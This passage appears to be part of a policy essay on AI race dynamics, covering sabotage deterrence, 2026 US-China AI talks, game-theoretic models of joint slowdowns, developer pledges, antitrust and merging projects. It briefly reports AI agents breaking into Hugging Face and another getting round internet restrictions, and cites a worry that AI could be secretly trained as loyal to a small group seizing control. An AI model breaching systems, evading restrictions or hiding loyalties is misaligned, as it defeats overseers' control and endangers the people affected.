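Katzke and Futerman support the claim that states would attack by citing *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game in which people play governments and companies in an AI race. The runners-up regularly started direct military conflicts, though international agreements also recurred. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) based their account of the game on what facilitators noticed while running 43 games over four years, not on a controlled experiment. The designers decide how powerful the final technology is, and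 a player who starts a war loses nothing outside the game. So the game can show that reasonable people find an attack plausible when the rules make losing the race disastrous, but not how likely a real government would be to order one.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of attack could promote stability. They proposed that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. A state that expects its bid to fail has little reason to make one. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that the leading AI powers were already in this situation because large AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

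Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so a state that relies on it needs to know how far the rival has got. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate after an attack, so its threat works even if the attack takes it by surprise.

A developer's progress is hard to observe. Satellites can detect data centres, but computing power is a poor guide to what a developer has achieved, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 showed. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply much of the missing information, and they also favour inspections. Katzke and Futerman similarly doubt that a large project could stay secret. These are good reasons to think a rival would learn that a project exists, but its spies could more easily miss a sudden improvement in the project's methods.

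It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns especially about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and progress accelerates sharply. But research may be automated gradually. OpenAI's agents completed a growing share of its research tasks during 2026 without crossing any obvious threshold. A rival might find each step too small to justify an attack until it was too late. A vague threshold could still deter a cautious government, which would stay well below it, but a government under pressure to compete may keep testing where it lies.

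Sabotage can also fail. A developer with copies of its models and code can repair the damage and start again, perhaps with better security and more convinced that it has an enemy. The victim may also retaliate with greater force. To limit this danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But these measures also make attacks easier to order. If the harm from acting in the earlier example fell from 20 to 10, the state would act at a suspicion of 20 per cent instead of 40. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes a strike on a harmless project more likely.

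Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). As the title suggests, they argue that deterrence is better than the alternatives. For that argument to work, deterrence only has to be safer than an unrestrained race or an agreement nobody keeps.

### One project, many firms and a third state

Sabotage is less likely to work when several developers could reach the same goal. In the earlier example, an attack on a single national project works half the time. With three firms, the attacker has to stop all of them, which happens only 12.5 per cent of the time if the attacks succeed or fail independently. Even if the whole campaign still costs 20, it is never worthwhile, because it reduces the expected loss by at most 12.5.

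Disabling only the leading developer would gain the attacker very little. The top American developers were so close in 2026 that losing the best one would have set the American frontier back by a few months at most. Having several close developers therefore protects a country from sabotage and makes threats of sabotage less effective at deterring it. The exception is an attack on something all the developers need. Forethought suggests that China might blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, to slow a merged American project. A blockade would hurt separate firms just as much.

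Several firms are also harder for a rival state to monitor than one, because any of them could make the decisive advance and the rival's spies have to follow them all. The firms' own government also has more trouble keeping a promise of restraint, because it has to know what every firm is doing and be able to stop it.

A single project makes such a promise easier, but it is also a clearer signal of intent to beat a rival. Forethought expects that merging American projects would prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the results, and might lead to earlier, more serious attacks. China can interpret four firms selling chatbots as ordinary commerce, but it would find it much harder to see a national project that way if the project's stated purpose were to beat China.

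Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that a close rival has some reason not to attack, because it might win the race. A third state with nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry has no such hope. Russia might therefore find sabotage more attractive than China does, even though it puts much less competitive pressure on American developers. Russia could also act secretly and leave the United States to blame China. Or China and Russia might each wait for the other to risk confronting the United States, so that neither does.

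A third state is also difficult to include in an agreement. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A state far behind in AI could give the same reason for refusing limits on it.

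### Running a programme without provoking an attack

Fear of provoking a rival could affect how a government runs its AI programme. The most difficult choice is how much to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman point out that if rivals can steal the project's results, the project helps them keep up, and if they can't, they may turn to force. A government with a modest project gains by letting rivals see how modest it is, while a government close to dominance has good reason to hide its progress. Rivals know this, so they will tend to take secrecy as a sign that a government is close to dominance.

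Protecting a project from theft can make it easier to destroy. The strictest precautions, such as disconnecting computers from outside networks and watching staff closely, are easiest to take at a few central sites, which a single attack could disable. Dispersing the data centres makes them harder to destroy but gives spies more places to get in. Putting some in allied countries also spreads the risk, though each host may become a target and will probably want a say in how the developer uses the data centres it hosts.

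The pace and presentation of a programme matter because rivals have to infer its purpose from what they can see. A government that adds data centres steadily looks less threatening than one that suddenly announces a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman say that China and Russia also have clear reason to worry when American advocates write about using AI for "robust military superiority", as Dario Amodei did in 2024. Forethought says that leaders who justify a merged project by the need to beat China may find it politically harder at home to slow down at the critical moment, even if the merger has given them a larger lead.

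### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would hold an official dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place that September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

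At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, Trump and President Xi Jinping formally made the dialogue permanent and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI. Both texts describe exchanges of views on risks and benefits, but neither limits what developers may build. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

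The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If such agents entered a Chinese government network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that such unauthorised access would be a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then both governments would have to agree on which ones to pass on. With more developers, more accidents are possible and more companies have to report them.

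But neither government can learn from news of accidents how close the other is to dominance, which is the main uncertainty behind a decision to attack. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat broader purpose, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Knowing how a rival tests its models may build some trust, but it doesn't reveal the results.

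The United States tried to protect its lead in the week that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. It increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. This is close to Jervis's security dilemma, because measures that Washington considers protective look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was developing its own.

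According to the Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi used the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November to call for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump included super intelligence among the areas for cooperation. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase both governments had used since their May summit. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

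The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Unless each side can check that the other is complying, the agreement does little to solve Fearon's commitment problem.

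Russia took part in a separate three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The joint text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

The September texts had also promised another exchange on AI in or by November. Neither government seems to have reported an AI session separate from the presidents' own meeting. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

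Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. VOA reported that he said the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that belief gives China a reason not to attack but also a reason to keep racing.

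## Slowing down together and reducing the number of projects

A developer that slows down alone achieves little, as Gan's restrained lab shows. Developers can instead agree to slow down together, or merge so that fewer of them have to agree. But each party to an agreement would gain by secretly going faster than it promised.

### Why agreement gets harder with more developers

Economists analyse this problem with a simple game about cartels. Suppose *N* firms share a market worth 1 a year, so each earns 1/*N* while they all keep the agreement. A firm that cheats takes the whole market for one year. The others then retaliate, and nobody earns anything from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth (1/*N*)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1, so the agreement holds only if

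δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

When there are more firms, a firm that cheats can take more from the others in the first year and has a smaller share of its own to lose afterwards.

The year in this game stands for the time the others need to notice the cheating and respond. If they need *k* years, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*. The longest delay that an agreement can survive then depends on the number of firms:

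| Firms | Weight needed if detection takes a year | Longest delay if δ = 0.8 | Longest delay if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 37 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 22 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6 months | 2 months |

Even a patient AI developer may give next year little weight, because the contest might be over by then. If there is a 40 per cent chance of that whatever the firms do, the weight on next year, δ, can't be higher than 0.6. If detecting cheating takes a year, that is enough to sustain a joint slowdown between two firms, but not among three.

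When leads are unequal, some firms have more reason to cheat than others. If three firms have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the market and any of them could take all of it by cheating, they would need weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively to keep to the agreement, so the smallest firm is the most likely to cheat. But a developer far behind the frontier probably can't take the whole market. If the smallest firm could reach only 30 per cent, a weight of 0.67 would be enough to stop it from cheating. The leader may be less reliable than its large share suggests, because it has less to fear from a breakdown. If it would still earn 50 after the agreement collapsed, the weight it needs rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

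### Two firms that fear the same disaster

Unlike cartel members, who only want higher profits, AI developers may also want to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them all. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when that shared interest is enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Pausing doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

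A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety, which is what pacing means in the model, they grow at *g*(α − β). The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the yearly risk of disaster in a race that starts level with safety:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
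- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing under all circumstances is not.

To put numbers on this, let α be 40 per cent a year, β 20 per cent and *g* one half, and let the hazard be the same however far ahead of safety the firms get. Racing then makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and pacing by 10. The cutoffs are yearly hazards of 10 and 20 per cent. Below the first, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk it brings. This region includes some terrible risks. At a hazard just under 10 per cent a year, a decade of racing has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and the firms race anyway because they count only their own profits. (Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.)

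In the middle region, the firms may end up in either the pacing or the racing equilibrium. With a hazard of 15 per cent and a discount rate of 25 per cent, pacing for ever is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing is worth only 5 times. But a firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down alone, because the result depends on what its rival does after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race.

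If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it can wait for the rival, and the two then move forward together. This fails if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing in the meantime, that the leader would rather keep its lead. Faster safety research helps in this model because it lets firms go faster without danger. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 4 and 8 per cent. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs offset part of any safety gain by speeding up.

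In the cartel game, firms need patience to cooperate because a firm that cheats earns extra profit for a year. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so cheating doesn't bring a year of extra profit. If the hazard is always below the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to mutual racing, by threatening to race forever after any breach.

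Secrecy brings the problem back. In a further version, rivals see a new capability only after a fixed lag, when its owner deploys it. A firm can then race unobserved and keep the lead it has built even after its rival finds out. With the numbers above, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough:

| Yearly hazard | Longest hidden lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 10.5% | 4 months |
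| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

If growth, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, as they might during a takeoff, every lag in the table would be ten times shorter, and an eight-month lag would shrink to less than a month. Developers already keep models to themselves for longer than that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can examine a company's internal models before deployment.

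The model has only two firms, and the danger doesn't depend on how many others there are. The cartel game suggests that a larger group would need to detect violations faster. A larger group is also more likely to have at least one member break the agreement.

### Paying a rival in technology

A leader could also try to persuade a rival to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The idea comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was one reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons, though critics argue that it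 also spread weapons technology.

Paying the laggard to stop racing would work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once the laggard is too far behind to race effectively. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain.

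When being first matters a great deal and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, as a toy example, that winning is worth 100, and that the laggard would also earn 10 from everyday products if it kept racing. The technology on offer is worth 30 to the laggard, and sharing it lowers the leader's payoff by 15. The laggard accepts if its chance of winning is at most 20 per cent, since racing is then worth at most 20 + 10. The leader offers the deal only if the laggard's withdrawal is worth at least 15 to it. If lower accident risk accounts for 5 of that, the other 10 must come from removing the laggard's chance of winning, so that chance must be at least 10 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the leader gains too little to offer the deal, and the laggard keeps racing for the sake of its products.

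Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even when neither side can fully observe the other. They are harder to design for AI than for nuclear power, because the laggard could use the same general model to serve customers and to speed up the research it has promised to give up. A leader with several rivals also needs each of them to be a suitable distance behind. American policy towards China went in the opposite direction in 2026, with tighter controls on chips alongside a dialogue on AI.

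### What developers promised in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It revised that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which did not commit any company to anything. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

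Actual pauses followed in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more work in September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Each company paused to deal with problems in its own systems, not as part of an exchange with rivals, and might have done so even without competitors.

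The proposal for a joint slowdown came on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
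2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk also backed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would make cooperation harder because companies would advance as fast as before while their rivals saw less of their capabilities.

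Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump at first rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

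| Step in 2026 | Who is bound | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Anthropic | The company, which can revise it again |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | Nobody | |
| Pauses, August and September | The company that paused | Its own judgement of when it is safe to resume |
| Promise to admit evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their reputations |
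| White House Accord, September | The companies that signed | Reputation and political pressure |

The evaluators matter most for a later agreement, because they could shorten the time a company can race unobserved. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Payment could also compromise the evaluators. The American Conservative's hostile article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* states that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

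### From October to December

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay training a new model by more than a month. Amodei said on 30 November that the first and most expensive stage of training would start in January instead of November, so that Anthropic could better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

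*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders would still find it hard to detect a pause of that length. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, but accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

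No other developer seems to have announced a matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. This is weak evidence that Google didn't slow down, because it must have done most of the work on those models earlier. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, after deciding on its delay. To find out whether anybody slowed down, outsiders would need to know when training runs started and how much computing power they used.

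Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asked for legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. The legislated wait would slow a fast developer proportionally more. If a new generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time. If AI cuts the building time to a month, the same wait could stretch it to four.

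OpenAI answered the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass humans, and to raise the limit as developers prove that their safeguards work. It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Rivals could hardly enforce a limit if each could choose how to measure it. According to the article, OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

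*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported at the start of December that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September essay. The only clear slowdown that autumn was a delay by one company, on terms it had set for itself.

A law that bound every American developer would still leave out China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. If a year is enough, the United States could do it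 by slowing down alone and using up its lead, but if it takes ten years, an agreement with China is necessary.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A company can legally slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, but rivals who promise each other to slow down can be forming an illegal cartel. The agreement may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

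Within days of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind them, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies conspired to slow AI down and gave paying customers less than they should have received. The complaint relies largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September and also cites the July statement, according to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). In those replies, the executives welcomed the idea of a slower pace but did not name a common speed or a date, which should make it harder to prove that the companies agreed to restrict anything.

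Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads Amodei's essay as a request for an antitrust waiver so that rivals can discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis in the cartel game, because companies that know one another's plans and can quickly punish cheating are well placed both to limit a danger together and to overcharge customers. One safeguard would be to have evaluators report to a government agency instead of to rival companies.

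A common rule set by law avoids most of the antitrust problem because each developer is obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. It also covers developers that would never have agreed. But established companies can shape a law to suit themselves. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules while the makers of many small models can't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but UA.News notes that he hasn't said where the line would be. A low threshold could unintentionally reduce the number of developers.

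### One project instead of several

Merging developers reduces the number of parties that have to agree, but in the cartel game the benefit depends on how many firms remain. Going from four firms to three lowers the weight each must place on next year's income for the agreement to hold only from 0.75 to 0.67, while going from two to one removes the need for an agreement. Merging two of four companies would therefore help much less than merging all four.

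Forethought examined merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence into a single project. This would certainly reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might have restrained the separate companies anyway. A merger would also remove some useful rivalry, since competitors have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

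Merging US projects could widen or narrow the country's lead over China. If pooled compute widened the lead, the United States would have more time to slow down later. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and might organise one faster.

The effect of a merger on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, which could cancel that advantage. Some weak points depend on the number of staff and buildings, not organisations, so a very large project might have more of them than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the technology from minor groups than from China, one of the most capable attackers. The government could also improve security without a merger by requiring high standards from every company.

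Forethought worries most about concentrated power. With only one project, no Western rival would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and nothing would force the project to sell its best systems to the public, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. Someone could also train the AI to be secretly loyal to a small group, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it. Close ties between the project and the government would remove another check, and at worst a few people could use the project to seize permanent control. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses that it is very unsure.

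### The best case for a merger

The case for merging is strongest if the most dangerous stage of AI development is short and arrives soon. Suppose four American developers are within four months of one another, and the leader is one month ahead of the second and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The leader can pause for only a month without losing first place, but a project that merged all four could pause for nearly nine. To pause, it wouldn't need a competitor's consent, an antitrust waiver or a court to enforce a promise. It could also move its best researchers to whichever safety problem turned out to be hardest, and its teams would learn immediately from one another's accidents.

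A single project would also make it easier for the American government to promise restraint and for China to check that promise. With fewer developers, there are fewer that might release a system they shouldn't.

This case assumes that the merger is quick and that the merged project uses its lead for safety. If combining the companies' staff and computer systems took six months, and work stopped during that time, only three of the nine months would be left. China might also speed up as soon as it heard about the plan. If the project's managers or the president were determined to go faster, cautious staff would have no rival American developer to join.

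Companies could prepare now to merge later. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A promise like this lets companies compete for most of the takeoff but stops them when racing is most dangerous. But each trailing company would have to admit that it had lost, and rivals only a few months apart could disagree for a long time about who was ahead.

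Forethought suggests ways to limit the power of a merged project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and restricting its political lobbying. Parliaments in several countries could also share control over it. But these rules would last only as long as someone could enforce them, whereas competitors restrain a company whether or not it wants to be restrained. A government could in a single day cancel the other companies' right to sell access to the models, and rebuilding a rival absorbed by the merger might take years.
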